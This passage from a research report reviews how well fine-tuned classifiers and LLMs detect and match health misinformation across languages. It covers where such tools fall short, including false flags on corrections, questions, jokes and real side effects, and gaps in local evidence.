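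In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) tested detectors on nine datasets. They found that the detectors did poorly on unseen data in general, but better on the part that overlapped with their training data. Using clusters to identify this part quickly improved F1 on unseen datasets by 0.1 to 0.2. A platform could use a similar check to send unfamiliar posts to a person instead of acting on an unreliable score.

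### When an LLM rewrites the claim

A classifier can also fail on a claim it has seen before if the wording is new. Chong, Tang and Tung (2025), in *MPCG*, measured a large drop in performance on reworded claims, though these were political claims rather than health claims. An LLM restated 678 claims that PolitiFact had rated from the viewpoints of a Democrat, a Republican and a moderate, over three rounds. The classifiers then labelled each version true, half true or false.

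| Model | Macro-F1 on original claims | Macro-F1 after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 71.7 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples | 69.1 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 68.4 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 61.2 | 44.4 |

DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, had the largest drop, at 35.6 points. The paper's summary reports the same drop as 49.7% of the original score. The second and third rounds made little further difference.

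But the rewriting changed the claims as well as the words. The LLM was prompted to reinterpret each claim from a political viewpoint, and the first-round versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.644 to the originals. Chong and colleagues therefore could not keep PolitiFact's ratings. They used Llama 3.1 8B to label the new versions by comparing them with the evidence PolitiFact had used for the original claims, which may not be enough to judge a claim that has changed.

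The new labels are also doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 61.2 against PolitiFact's ratings on the original claims. On the first-round claims, it scored just 44.4 against labels it had produced itself under different instructions. Bad labels and changed claims must account for part of the 35.6-point fall, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the new wording.

A fairer test would use only rewrites that people have confirmed make the same claim as the original, and would keep the original's label. "Our children became autistic because of the measles vaccine" would qualify as a rewrite of B, but "Some parents blame the measles vaccine for autism" would not, because it is true. Chong and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2024, that comes closer to this. When it changed the style of fake news, detectors' F1 fell by up to 38%. Rewording therefore probably does make detectors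 substantially worse, but how much it affects classifiers of health posts is still unclear.

### LLM verdicts in 2026 and the effect of evidence

In August 2026, Deka and Singh tested how well LLMs classify 1,752 health claims from five existing collections as "supported", "contradicted" or "unaddressed". Without extra training or retrieved papers, the best LLM was Qwen3.5-27B, with a macro-F1 of 0.450. When the LLMs were given papers from PubMed, the best was Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.431. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.483 after fine-tuning. BioBERT, a far smaller model that gives only a verdict, scored higher than all three, at 0.560.

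But BioBERT had the advantage of being trained on other claims from the same five collections, and 588 of the test claims shared their reference evidence with a training claim. Without the overlapping claims, the average for BioBERT and similar classifiers fell only from 0.547 to 0.529, so the overlap explains little of their lead. However, the training and test claims came from the same datasets, and the classifiers might lose their lead on a new topic, as other fine-tuned models have.

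Deka and Singh measured the effect of evidence by giving some systems the claim alone, some the claim with papers found on PubMed, and some the claim with the dataset's reference evidence. These systems had to return only a label.

| Input | Average macro-F1, LLMs | Average macro-F1, BioBERT and similar classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| Claim and PubMed papers | 0.343 | 0.386 |
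| Claim and reference evidence | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The LLMs given only the claim scored barely above the 0.32 or so expected from random guessing among the three answers. Adding reference evidence nearly doubled their score. Adding retrieved papers instead produced only about 4% of that improvement, and it made the smaller classifiers much worse. The LLMs could use good evidence, but the search rarely found it. Where the source paper was known, it appeared in the first ten results only 22% of the time.

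Deka and Singh also measured this claim by claim. For each one they recorded the probability p that a classifier gave to the correct answer with each kind of input, and calculated

share recovered = (p with retrieved papers − p with claim only) / (p with reference evidence − p with claim only)

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 with the claim only, 0.9 with reference evidence and 0.3 with retrieved papers. The share recovered is (0.3 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = −0.2, which is negative because the retrieved papers lowered the probability of the right answer. For BioBERT the average share was −0.11, counting only claims on which reference evidence helped and limiting each value to between −1 and 1.

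The average conceals large differences between the five collections. These are the macro-F1 scores of the LLMs that returned only a label:

| Collection | Claim only | With PubMed papers |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthFC | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| HealthVer | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| PUBHEALTH | 0.257 | 0.224 |

Retrieval helped most with PubMedQA and SciFact, whose claims are close to the contents of research papers. It made results slightly worse on PUBHEALTH, which includes public health news and misinformation and supplied more than half of the test claims. Checking such claims may require news reports or official guidance, which PubMed does not include. Deka and Singh say that retrieval often harms results on HealthFC as well as PUBHEALTH. On HealthFC, it did harm the smaller classifiers, but the LLMs gained 14 points. Using retrieval only for the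 collections where it had helped the classifiers raised the LLMs' overall score to 0.381. That figure is optimistic, because Deka and Singh chose those collections using results on the same test claims.

When an LLM writes evidence to justify its verdict, that evidence also needs checking. Two biotechnology students reviewed 100 outputs from Deka and Singh's systems. They agreed on whether the verdict was correct in 69 cases, and judged it correct in only 13 of those. Their kappa was 0.265, so the exact proportion is unreliable, but the result gives no reason to trust the systems without review. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, September 2026) tested eight LLMs on 17 claims about medical causes. The models had high recall but were often poor at rejecting unsupported claims and at citing valid papers. Seventeen claims is a very small sample, but accepting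 unsupported causes is a serious fault in a tool meant to catch posts like B.

In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (April 2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were significantly less accurate on news about COVID-19 and public health than on news about AI and technology. Medical training does not necessarily help, since the medical model MedGemma-27B did about as well as GPT-4o-mini and the general-purpose Qwen models on reproductive health videos in *RELIANCE* (June 2026). *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (June 2026) tested a related task, sorting Reddit replies to misinformation into those that believe it, those that correct it and the rest. Fine-tuned models beat all the LLMs and other models that worked without training examples, mainly because they recognised belief better.

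None of these studies used COVID19-FNIR or CONSTRAINT, so their scores cannot be compared directly with the 95% or more that simple classifiers reach on those datasets. They also don't show whether an LLM or a fine-tuned classifier would do better on a new topic. LLMs may lose less performance, since in the results from Chong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with instructions alone started below DeBERTa and finished above it, but this is weak evidence because the labels are doubtful.

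The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are much more capable than the open models that Deka and Singh tested. They would probably recall more of the research and write better searches, and they could look beyond PubMed for guidance and news. There is plenty of evidence on the MMR claim, so a capable LLM should have little trouble rejecting B. But for a rumour about a disease that appeared last week, there may be no evidence to retrieve, and "unaddressed" would be the right answer even if the rumour later turned out to be false.

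## Accuracy across languages

Post C is post B in Spanish: "Esas vacunas del sarampión volvieron autistas a nuestros hijos." Matching it to the English claim about MMR and autism requires comparing texts in two languages. Most research on health misinformation does not address this problem. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, of which 72% studied only English and just two worked with several languages.

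A tool can do badly in a language because its model handles the language poorly, because fact-checkers have published few verdicts in it, or because nobody has published the local medical evidence needed to judge a rumour. A better model can fix only the first problem, so it matters which one causes a low score.

### Translation or one shared embedding space

One way to match post C is to translate everything into English and then run the usual matching steps. This should work well because C is short and plain, and a good translation of it is almost identical to B.

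The other way is to keep each text in its own language and use an embedding model that covers many languages, such as LaBSE, which covers at least 109. As Quelle, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Lost in Translation* (2023), LaBSE is trained partly by filling in hidden words in pairs of sentences that are translations of each other. This pushes the model to represent both languages in the same way. The system can then compare C directly with the English claim.

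Translation often fails on idioms and wordplay. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which one German post compares believing in elections to believing that the "Ordnungsamt" cleans the kitchen. The Ordnungsamt is the local public order office, but "Ordnung" also means tidiness. The English translation, "the regulatory office cleans the kitchen", loses this double meaning.

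Names of drugs and vaccines cause similar problems. Spanish speakers often call the MMR vaccine "triple vírica" or "triple viral", and a word-for-word translation of either would contain neither "MMR" nor "measles". Translation can also remove clues about place. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that educational institutions would reopen on 18 January. The English version could refer to any country, but the original was in Bengali, which suggests Bangladesh.

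A shared embedding space avoids translation errors, but its accuracy depends on how well the model handles each language. Both methods can fail on posts that mix languages. An Indian parent might write "Bachchon ko MMR vaccine mat lagwao, autism ho jata hai", which warns parents against the vaccine by claiming it causes autism. The post is in Hindi, written in Latin letters with English medical terms. Software that first identifies the language may misidentify it and then use the wrong translator or search the wrong archive.

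BM25, which counts shared words, performed poorly on Thai and Burmese in Pikuliak and colleagues' tests because these languages do not normally put spaces between words. Either method needs optical character recognition to read text inside images. When Pikuliak and colleagues checked 100 pairs of posts and fact-checks by hand, 13 made sense only with the picture or video.

### Results on MultiClaim and SemEval-2025 Task 7

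Pikuliak and colleagues built MultiClaim, a dataset of 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,092 social media posts in 27. They paired posts with fact-checks by following links in the fact-checkers' articles and in the warnings that Facebook and Instagram displayed. In 4,212 of the 31,305 pairs, the post and the fact-check are in different languages. SemEval-2025 Task 7, a competition for research teams, used part of this dataset for training and newer posts for testing.

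The table gives success@10, the share of cases in which the right fact-check is among the first ten results. TIFIN India and RACAI are two of the best teams in the competition.

| Year | System | Text compared | Same language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | BM25 | Original | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 2023 | BM25 | English translation | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 2023 | MPNet, a multilingual embedding model | Original | 0.70 | 0.21 |
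| 2023 | GTR-T5-Large, an English embedding model | English translation | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 2025 | RACAI | Original | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| 2025 | TIFIN India | English translation | 0.938 | 0.810 |

In 2023, translation was better by 35 points across languages. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared, which Peng and colleagues attribute to better multilingual models. The two 2025 systems also differ in that only TIFIN India's reranked its results, using a large LLM, while RACAI's did no reranking.

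Lenc, Cífka and colleagues (2025), in *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, still preferred translation and used only English text because multilingual models had done worse in their early tests. Across languages, their multilingual model mGTE scored 0.574 on the original texts, while their best model, which was about 20 times as large, scored 0.775 on translations. GTE, an English model much closer to mGTE in size, scored only 0.569 on the translations, so model size explains the difference better than translation does.

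The competition's best system had a success@10 of 96.0% within one language and 85.9% across languages. This gap of ten points is a poor measure of the language barrier, for several reasons:

- In the same-language track, systems searched only claims in the post's language, of which there were just 583 for Thai. In the cross-language track they searched all 272,447.
- The organisers put some same-language pairs into the cross-language track, so that systems could not simply ignore claims in the post's own language. These make up 1,923 of its 5,322 pairs, or 36%, and probably make the track easier.
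- Of the 3,399 pairs that really cross languages, 69% join a Hindi post to an English claim. Only 90 do not involve English at all, and only 40 join a Spanish post to an English claim, as post C would.
- Many valid links between posts and claims are missing from the data, especially across languages. A system that finds one of them gets no credit for it.

A high score can also reflect a small archive. The next table lists the ten languages in the same-language track by the number of checked claims systems had to search. BM25 used English translations here.

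| Language | Checked claims | BM25 | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 583 | 0.907 | 0.995 |
| Malay | 686 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| French | 6,316 | 0.822 | 0.972 |
| German | 7,485 | 0.812 | 0.958 |
| Polish | 8,796 | 0.732 | 0.926 |
| Turkish | 12,536 | 0.790 | 0.948 |
| Arabic | 21,153 | 0.846 | 0.986 |
| Spanish | 25,440 | 0.796 | 0.974 |
| Portuguese | 32,598 | 0.754 | 0.926 |
| English | 145,287 | 0.750 | 0.916 |

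Thai and Malay have the highest scores in both columns, while the best system did worst in English. Every test post had a matching fact-check, so Thai's score of 0.995 shows only that an existing match is easy to find among 583 claims. Detection may still miss many false posts in Thai, because they are less likely to have a matching fact-check.

Peng and colleagues conclude that languages missing from the training data remain a big challenge, because scores for Polish and Turkish were generally lower. The evidence for this is weak. The best system did as well in Polish as in Portuguese, and better in Turkish than in Portuguese or English, even though its training data included Portuguese and English. BM25 doesn't learn from training posts, yet it also did worst in Polish, so the Polish posts may simply have been harder to match.

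Health posts may be harder too. Pikuliak and colleagues found that all the methods they tested did worse on posts from the start of 2020 onwards, and traced most of this drop to posts about COVID-19.

### Languages that lose and claims that come up too often

*Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* tested how well six open LLMs judge whether a fact-check applies to a post, using 16,000 pairs in 20 languages. With English instructions, the average macro-F1 was 67.2 out of 100 when post and fact-check were in the same language and 61.0 when they were not. The best model, Qwen3 14B with instructions to reason step by step, scored 85.2 on same-language pairs and 78.2 on cross-language pairs.

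The researchers then translated the instructions into the language of the post. On average, this raised scores by about 4 points for Germanic languages such as German and Dutch, and by 2.5 to 3.5 points for Slavic ones. Scores fell most for Burmese, by up to 14 points on average. They also fell for Korean and Thai with both Qwen models. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 14B's scores fell by 26 points in both Burmese and Malay.

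This comparison used Burmese and Malay posts both times and changed only the language of the instructions. With English instructions, Qwen3 14B scored 86 on the Burmese pairs, slightly above its average across all 20 languages. Operators can therefore avoid most of this loss by writing their instructions in English. The study did not test posts that mix languages.

It also looked for checked claims that embedding models return too often. For 1,239 pairs from MultiClaim, the entry that the model Multilingual E5 most often ranked first was a fragment of JavaScript code archived by mistake. It came first for 12 posts and was in the top 20 for 159. A bare Google Drive link, a claim about what the Philippine politician Rodrigo Duterte had said on COVID-19, and a claim about vaccination each came first five times. The most common topic among the retrieved claims was COVID-19, flu and PCR testing.

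The code and the link are obvious errors that cleaning the archive would remove. It is less clear that the real claims were wrong matches, because the published counts do not separate right matches from wrong ones, and claims about COVID-19 should come up often if many posts are about COVID-19. Using an LLM, Qwen3 8B, to check the retrieved claims still helped, raising the share of posts whose top claim was the right one from 38.8% to 63.1%.

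### The same health claims in eleven languages

Testing the same claims in every language shows more directly how much the model contributes to differences in accuracy. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) does this for health claims. Annotators used 93 documents from the WHO website to write 848 English claims that the documents supported, refuted or left unresolved. Human translators then translated the documents and claims into ten African languages. Because the content is the same in every language, differences in score must come from the models or the translations.

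In one task, the software had to find the sentences in a document that settle a claim. Azime and colleagues scored it with nDCG@3, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to a right sentence near the top of the list:

nDCG@3 = (r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/log₂4) / (the same sum for the best possible order)

Here r is 1 if the sentence in that place is right and 0 if not. If a claim has one right sentence and the software puts it second, the score is 1/log₂3, or about 0.63.

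In another task, a model had to judge the claim. For this task, the table gives the accuracy of AfriqueQwen-14B, an LLM adapted to African languages, after it was fine-tuned and given the right evidence with each claim. For finding evidence, the table gives the results of AfriE5, the embedding model with the best average across African languages.

| Language | Finding the evidence (nDCG@3) | Judging the claim with evidence (accuracy) |
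|---|---|---|
| English | 0.742 | 65% |
| Swahili | 0.527 | 66% |
| Shona | 0.455 | 64% |
| Wolof | 0.443 | 47% |
| isiZulu | 0.442 | 64% |
| Hausa | 0.419 | 64% |
| Oromo | 0.395 | 63% |
| Amharic | 0.371 | 64% |
| Twi | 0.363 | 45% |
| Igbo | 0.361 | 61% |
| Yoruba | 0.290 | 62% |

Finding evidence was much harder in every African language than in English. When the LLM was given the right sentences, it scored within four points of its English result, or slightly above it, in eight of the ten African languages, but far lower in Twi and Wolof. For most of these languages, better search would probably help more than a better LLM. Larger embedding models made little difference, which suggests that the languages in the training data matter more than the model's size.

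Searching across languages was harder still. When systems had to find relevant documents in all eleven languages instead of only the language of the claim, their scores fell by roughly 50 to 70%.

Before fine-tuning, AfriqueQwen-14B was right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. It did equally badly in English, so poor handling of African languages cannot be the main reason. Adding three worked examples to the instructions raised its average in one test from 34% to 77%, which suggests that the instructions alone had not made the task clear. People wrote all the test claims by summarising or contradicting WHO documents. Real posts with slang, spelling mistakes and personal stories would probably be harder.

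Farid and colleagues' own experiment, on Bangla, has less clear results. They machine-translated transcripts of 286 English videos about mental health, and two native speakers corrected the translations. They then used small language models to pick out health claims and detect misinformation, and compared the output with expert annotations.

| Model | F1 in English | F1 in Bangla | Precision in Bangla | Recall in Bangla |
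|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Llama and Gemma did worse in Bangla, Qwen3-8B did equally well in both languages, and Phi-4 did far better in Bangla. Phi-4's result may partly reflect the instructions or the annotations, since there is no obvious reason a model would understand the translation better than the original. Every model missed many of the items it should have found, even in English. The translated transcripts also contain none of the remedies or phrases that Bangla speakers would bring up themselves.

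A detector trained in one language can work in another, but sharing a topic may matter more than how closely the languages are related. Farid and colleagues cite a study in which detectors transferred well between Arabic and Chinese, where both datasets were about COVID-19, and poorly between English and Polish, where the topics differed. Liu and Yue also warn against simple transfer and say that new languages often need their own annotation rules and model designs.

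### How often fact-checkers check the same claim in two languages

If few verdicts exist in one language, a matcher can use verdicts from another, provided that the same claims circulate in both. *Lost in translation* (2025), the final version of the study by Quelle and colleagues, measured how often fact-checkers meet the same claim, using 264,487 fact-checks on all subjects in 95 languages. The researchers computed LaBSE embeddings for the claims, linked those with very similar embeddings and treated each linked group as one claim. Fact-checkers had checked 10.26% of claims more than once, and 32.26% of these repeated claims appeared in more than one language. About 3% of all claims therefore appeared in more than one language.

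That 3% probably understates how many claims cross languages, because a rumour's spread into a language with no fact-checkers does not appear in the data. In the 2023 version of the study, Quelle and colleagues counted 181 member organisations of the International Fact-Checking Network, of which 86 worked in English, 11 in Spanish and 10 in French.

The figure also depends on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. In the 2023 version, 11.7% of fact-checks matched another at the chosen cosine similarity threshold of 0.875, compared with about 32% at 0.80 and 7% at 0.90. LaBSE may also miss translations. On MultiClaim, it found the right fact-check across languages only 22% of the time, although matching a messy post to a claim is harder than matching two clearly written claims.

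Quelle and colleagues report that 81% of the claims found in several languages stayed within one language family. This doesn't necessarily indicate a strong barrier between languages, because language families are very broad. English, Spanish and Hindi all belong to the Indo-European family.

Health claims seem to be among those that spread across languages. The word most typical of multilingual groups was "Pfizer", and "ivermectin" was unusually common in claims that fact-checkers had checked more than once. Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2023), in *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation*, studied false claims on Twitter that ivermectin was an effective treatment for COVID-19. Japanese users often found and widely shared English posts before English-speaking users did, so a Japanese fact-checker who waited for an English verdict could be too late.

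These findings support creating a shared archive of verdicts, which did not exist in 2023. It would be most useful for general claims. WHO's verdict on MMR and autism applies equally to posts B and C, and a Thai system could use it without waiting for a Thai fact-check. But claims change as they spread. Versions in different languages were less alike than versions in the same language, and the similarity between indirectly linked versions of a claim fell from 0.80 to 0.73 within a year. Someone should therefore check that an archived verdict still fits the post before a platform labels it.

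### Tiplines on WhatsApp

Platforms cannot scan private WhatsApp messages for false claims as they scan public posts, because the messages are encrypted. Tiplines rely on users instead. Someone who receives a doubtful message forwards it to a fact-checker's WhatsApp number, and software sends back an existing fact-check if it finds one. Messages without a match can go to the fact-checkers, who also learn from them which rumours are spreading. Meta pays some organisations to run tiplines, according to Quelle and colleagues.

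Meedan, a non-profit that builds software for fact-checkers, has worked on matching for tiplines in India. In 2021, a team led by Ashkan Kazemi that included Meedan's Scott Hale published a dataset for this purpose. According to Pikuliak and colleagues, Kazemi's team collected several million messages from tiplines and public chat groups in English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil, along with 150,000 fact-checks. The team used embeddings to select about 2,300 pairs, and the people who judged them found only about 250 real matches.

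This number is too small to give reliable scores for five languages, and it shows how expensive good test data is in languages that researchers have neglected. A wrong match on a tipline does less harm than a wrong public label, because it sends one person an irrelevant article, which that person can ignore before asking again if they wish. A tipline can therefore use a lower matching threshold than a platform that labels posts automatically.

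### When the local evidence is missing

Some rumours concern only one town or outbreak, so an existing verdict from elsewhere cannot be reused for them. Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues (2026) tested claims of this kind in *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification*. They collected 67 claims about COVID-19, Lassa fever, cholera, measles and mpox from Nigerian fact-checkers and labelled each one true, false or misleading. Their evidence combined WHO fact sheets, which cover how diseases spread and are treated, with reports from the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control and Prevention, which list cases and deaths by place.

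BERT without retrieved evidence performed best, with an accuracy of 71% and a weighted F1 of 0.66. Even if all 67 claims had been in the test set, the margin of error for accuracy would be about 11 percentage points either way. Adding retrieved evidence did not improve the results, which Bukar and colleagues attribute to the size and coverage of the evidence store. That explanation is plausible, but only a test with a larger store could confirm it.

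Such a store would need to include announcements from local health officials, as one of their examples shows. In April 2024, a video claimed that an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever had killed a student at a hospital in Lokoja, in Kogi State. Nobody could have checked this claim using WHO's fact sheet on Lassa fever or papers in PubMed. The state's health commissioner later announced that the patient had tested negative for Lassa. Until then, even a tool that understood every Nigerian language perfectly would have had nothing to check the video against.

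## What the tools wrongly flag and what they miss

Tools make some errors because evidence is missing, but they also make mistakes about thoroughly studied claims, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. A better model can prevent some of these mistakes, but others can't be prevented without context from outside the post or a decision by the platform about what it wants to flag.

### How often LLMs flag harmless posts

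*Beyond Binary Detection* describes a test of 21 LLMs on 390 Reddit posts that cancer specialists had labelled. The table shows five of the LLMs, each given one to five labelled examples per category.

| LLM | Released | Misinformation caught | Other posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 98% | 17% |
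| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | 98% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 96% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4o but wrongly flagged nearly as many posts. The two nano models did much worse, though their small size and low price would make them attractive to a platform with millions of posts to score.

These rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary feed, because the test contained many posts that only looked like misinformation. The specialists labelled 400 posts, including 200 that several LLMs had agreed were misinformation, and rejected the LLMs' label for at least 39 of those 200. GPT-4o flagged only 2.2% of the researchers' full collection of 133,813 posts, so it must have wrongly flagged far less than 17% of the harmless ones.

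Requiring two LLMs to agree barely helped. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash both flagged 16% of the harmless test posts. In the full collection, at least one of them flagged 4,883 posts, but both flagged only 1,730. They disagreed on the other 3,153, so one of them must have been wrong about each of those posts.

### Corrections that quote the claim

Post E ("No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism") repeats a false claim to deny it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces errors on such posts to a failure to distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that a vaccine alters DNA uses those words to assert something, while someone who quotes them to disagree only mentions them.

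The researchers tested several models on false posts about COVID-19 vaccines and on replies correcting them.

| Model | Corrections wrongly flagged | False posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained to detect fake news | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4 with better instructions | 4.2% | 10.4% |

RoBERTa, an older language model, flagged almost everything, whether true or false. GPT-4 raised fewer than half as many false alarms when its instructions explained the difference between making a claim and only mentioning it, gave examples and asked it to reason step by step, though it also had a few more misses.

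Words like "vaccine", "mRNA", "gene" and "please" were more common in the corrections that GPT-4 wrongly flagged, while words like "fake", "lies" and "misleading" were more common in those it did not flag. A calm, polite correction like E was therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged than one that called the claim a lie.

Tools that treat strong emotion as a sign of misinformation can wrongly flag posts that oppose it. Choi found more anger, disgust and sadness in tweets that opposed false claims about COVID-19 than in tweets that supported them. The differences were small, but they are a reason not to count an angry tone against a post.

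Most errors on posts like E should disappear with a capable LLM and clear instructions. A claim matcher also needs a stance check.

### Jokes and questions

People sometimes repeat a false claim as a joke, without believing it. In Choi and Ferrara's 2023 study, an LLM treated the tweet about connecting a newly vaccinated father to Bluetooth as support for a false claim, but the tweet was very likely a joke. *Beyond Binary Detection* lists sarcasm and humour among the cases that remain hard even for advanced models. The account's other posts and the replies often make a joke obvious, so giving the model that context should help, except when someone has copied the joke and posted it without the context.

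Questions are harder to classify because people disagree about whether they count as misinformation. A parent might write, "Is it true that the MMR jab causes autism? My son is due next week." Of the 1,730 cancer posts that both LLMs flagged, 32% only questioned the misinformation, and another 20% partly accepted it while asking about it. These shares are approximate because an LLM assigned the stances, and the best weighted F1 on that task was 0.67. The specialists also disagreed about a post asking whether anyone had tried Epsom salts for an inflamed prostate.

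Whether to flag such a question is a policy choice that no model can settle. Instead of putting a warning on the post, the platform could give the person asking a link to an answer.

Some questions do make a claim, however. "How do I protect my baby from the autism in the MMR vaccine?" assumes that the vaccine causes autism. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) describes a test of 15 LLMs on questions with false assumptions like this one. LLMs with better knowledge of the facts were not necessarily better at countering the assumption, and performance depended heavily on how the question included the false claim. Asking the LLM to write out a question's assumptions before judging the question might help, since it could then check them like any other claim.

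### Real side effects and disputed findings

Word-based classifiers and similarity thresholds can easily flag post F ("MMR can cause a fever"), although it is true. A capable LLM should classify it correctly, because fever is a well-known side effect.

Personal reports of real side effects are harder to classify. An invented example is "My daughter had a seizure with a high fever nine days after her MMR jab." This has the same form as post D ("My nephew stopped talking a week after his jab"), but doctors recognise seizures with fever as a rare side effect of the vaccine, so telling the two posts apart requires medical knowledge. With a new vaccine, even medical knowledge may not be enough, because the first reports of a real side effect can appear before any authority has confirmed it. Hiding those reports would also make the side effect harder to discover.

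Findings that were once disputed, such as the airborne spread of COVID-19, cause similar false alarms. Wührl and Klinger (2022) point out in *Entity-based Claim Representation Improves Fact-Checking of Medical Content in Tweets* that medical verdicts can change with new research, whereas the verdict on a political statement made at a particular moment is fairly stable. A medical tool therefore needs access to current evidence beyond what its model learnt in training.

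A platform can use current evidence to correct an old verdict only after that evidence has changed. Until then, it can avoid wrongly flagging disputed findings only by treating them as unsettled, and some false claims will then go unflagged for a while.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Little direct evidence shows which users' health posts are wrongly flagged. Patients and parents are likely to be among those affected, since they ask questions and describe their experiences. *Beyond Binary Detection* warns that strict moderation could suppress legitimate concerns, and nearly half of the posts that both LLMs flagged combined a request for information with the writer's own story or claim.

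Wrong flags may also affect pregnant women. *RELIANCE* describes a test of three moderation models on questions about pregnancy. One, from OpenAI, flagged 3.57% of users' requests and classified the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. That model screens for harmful content in general, not misinformation, but a platform that runs it alongside a misinformation detector would make the errors of both.

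The clearest figures on how wrong flags differ between social groups come from research on hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues tested GPT-4 on replies written to oppose hate speech, and it wrongly flagged 12% of those defending Jewish people and 1% of those defending women. Health classifiers may have similar biases, but these figures do not show that they do.

Wrong flags also harm people who correct false claims. Choi found that they tend to have older accounts and more followers than people who spread the claims, so mistakenly removing one of their corrections could keep it from a large audience.

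### Personal stories and implied claims

Post D only implies its false claim, so a tool that looks for an explicit one will miss it. Many fact-checking models are trained on short, edited sentences, but people on social media often mix a claim with a story about themselves. Wührl and Klinger cite a tweet that warns about a side effect of antidepressants and then describes how the writer nearly died of it.

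They therefore shortened each tweet to two medical terms and the relation between them, such as "S1 spike protein", "cause of" and "clotting problems". Fact-checking models did better on these short versions than on whole tweets. But people marked the terms and relations, which only works when the writer has expressed a relation. In D, the program would first have to infer one.

Clark and Joshi (2026), in *AI-Driven Reconstruction of Online Health Narratives Using Agent-Action-Outcome Modeling*, argue that claim-checking tools cannot follow stories, a problem they call narrative blindness. In one of their examples, a person with diabetes correctly writes that stable blood sugar matters and mentions a regular schedule of 20 units of insulin, then says they have started spacing out doses on good days to save money. A claim checker could rate every medical statement correct and still miss that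 spacing out doses this way can be fatal.

Clark and Joshi's system labels who did what in a story and what happened afterwards. For D, it should identify the nephew, the injection and the loss of speech, and link them in a diagram. They developed it with 2,000 passages from 704 Reddit threads that a biomedical researcher and a doctor had labelled. It found these parts of a story with an F1 of 0.850 on passages held back for testing, compared with 0.781 for a model based on word counts.

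Identifying which event led to which was much harder. The system uses fixed rules to separate stories where an action led to an outcome, such as taking a drug and feeling better, from those where an outcome led to an action, such as having low blood sugar and going to hospital. The rules were right on only 37% of 143 hand-labelled passages. They marked 47 passages as an outcome leading to an action, and only 13 of those were correct, a precision of 0.277. Because the sample is so small, the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.40. This is a serious weakness for a post like D, where the direction of cause is the main issue.

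Even a perfect diagram of D would show only what the writer implies, so someone would have to check whether vaccines cause loss of speech. Clark and Joshi did not test whether the diagrams help detect misinformation, and did not compare their system with a recent LLM. Today's best LLMs would probably spot the danger in the insulin story if an operator asked them to look for unsafe behaviour. In Clark and Joshi's earlier work, a word-count model found 12% of misinformation, while a system that combined an LLM with a database of medical facts found 72%.

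Better models can therefore recover many implied claims, but the platform still has to decide what to do with them. D may be an honest account by a worried relative. If so, labeling it false would be wrong about the events, whereas a link to the research on vaccines and autism would address only the suggested cause.

### Threads and coded words

People can also split a claim across several posts. For example, someone might write "My nephew had his MMR jab on Monday", then "By the next Monday he had stopped talking", and finally "The doctors call it a coincidence. You decide." A tool that scores each post separately would probably not flag any of them. Joining the posts before scoring them would help if one person wrote them all. Conversations are harder because the program has to determine who is talking about whom, and Clark and Joshi leave them to future work.

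Some users avoid known keywords by using altered spellings, symbols or code words that only their group understands. A fixed keyword list soon goes out of date, and adding ordinary words that have gained a second meaning causes false alarms. A language model can sometimes infer the meaning from the surrounding text, but it may need other posts from the same group to interpret a new code. Moderators who know the group can help keep the model current.

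A platform may miss banned claims even without such tricks. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) reports that after Facebook introduced its policies against vaccine misinformation, several prohibited topics made up a larger share of the posts the researchers followed. One was severe adverse reactions, which included the claim that vaccines cause autism. The total number of such posts may not have risen, and the finding does not show whether people had disguised their wording or Facebook had missed plain statements.

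### Short videos

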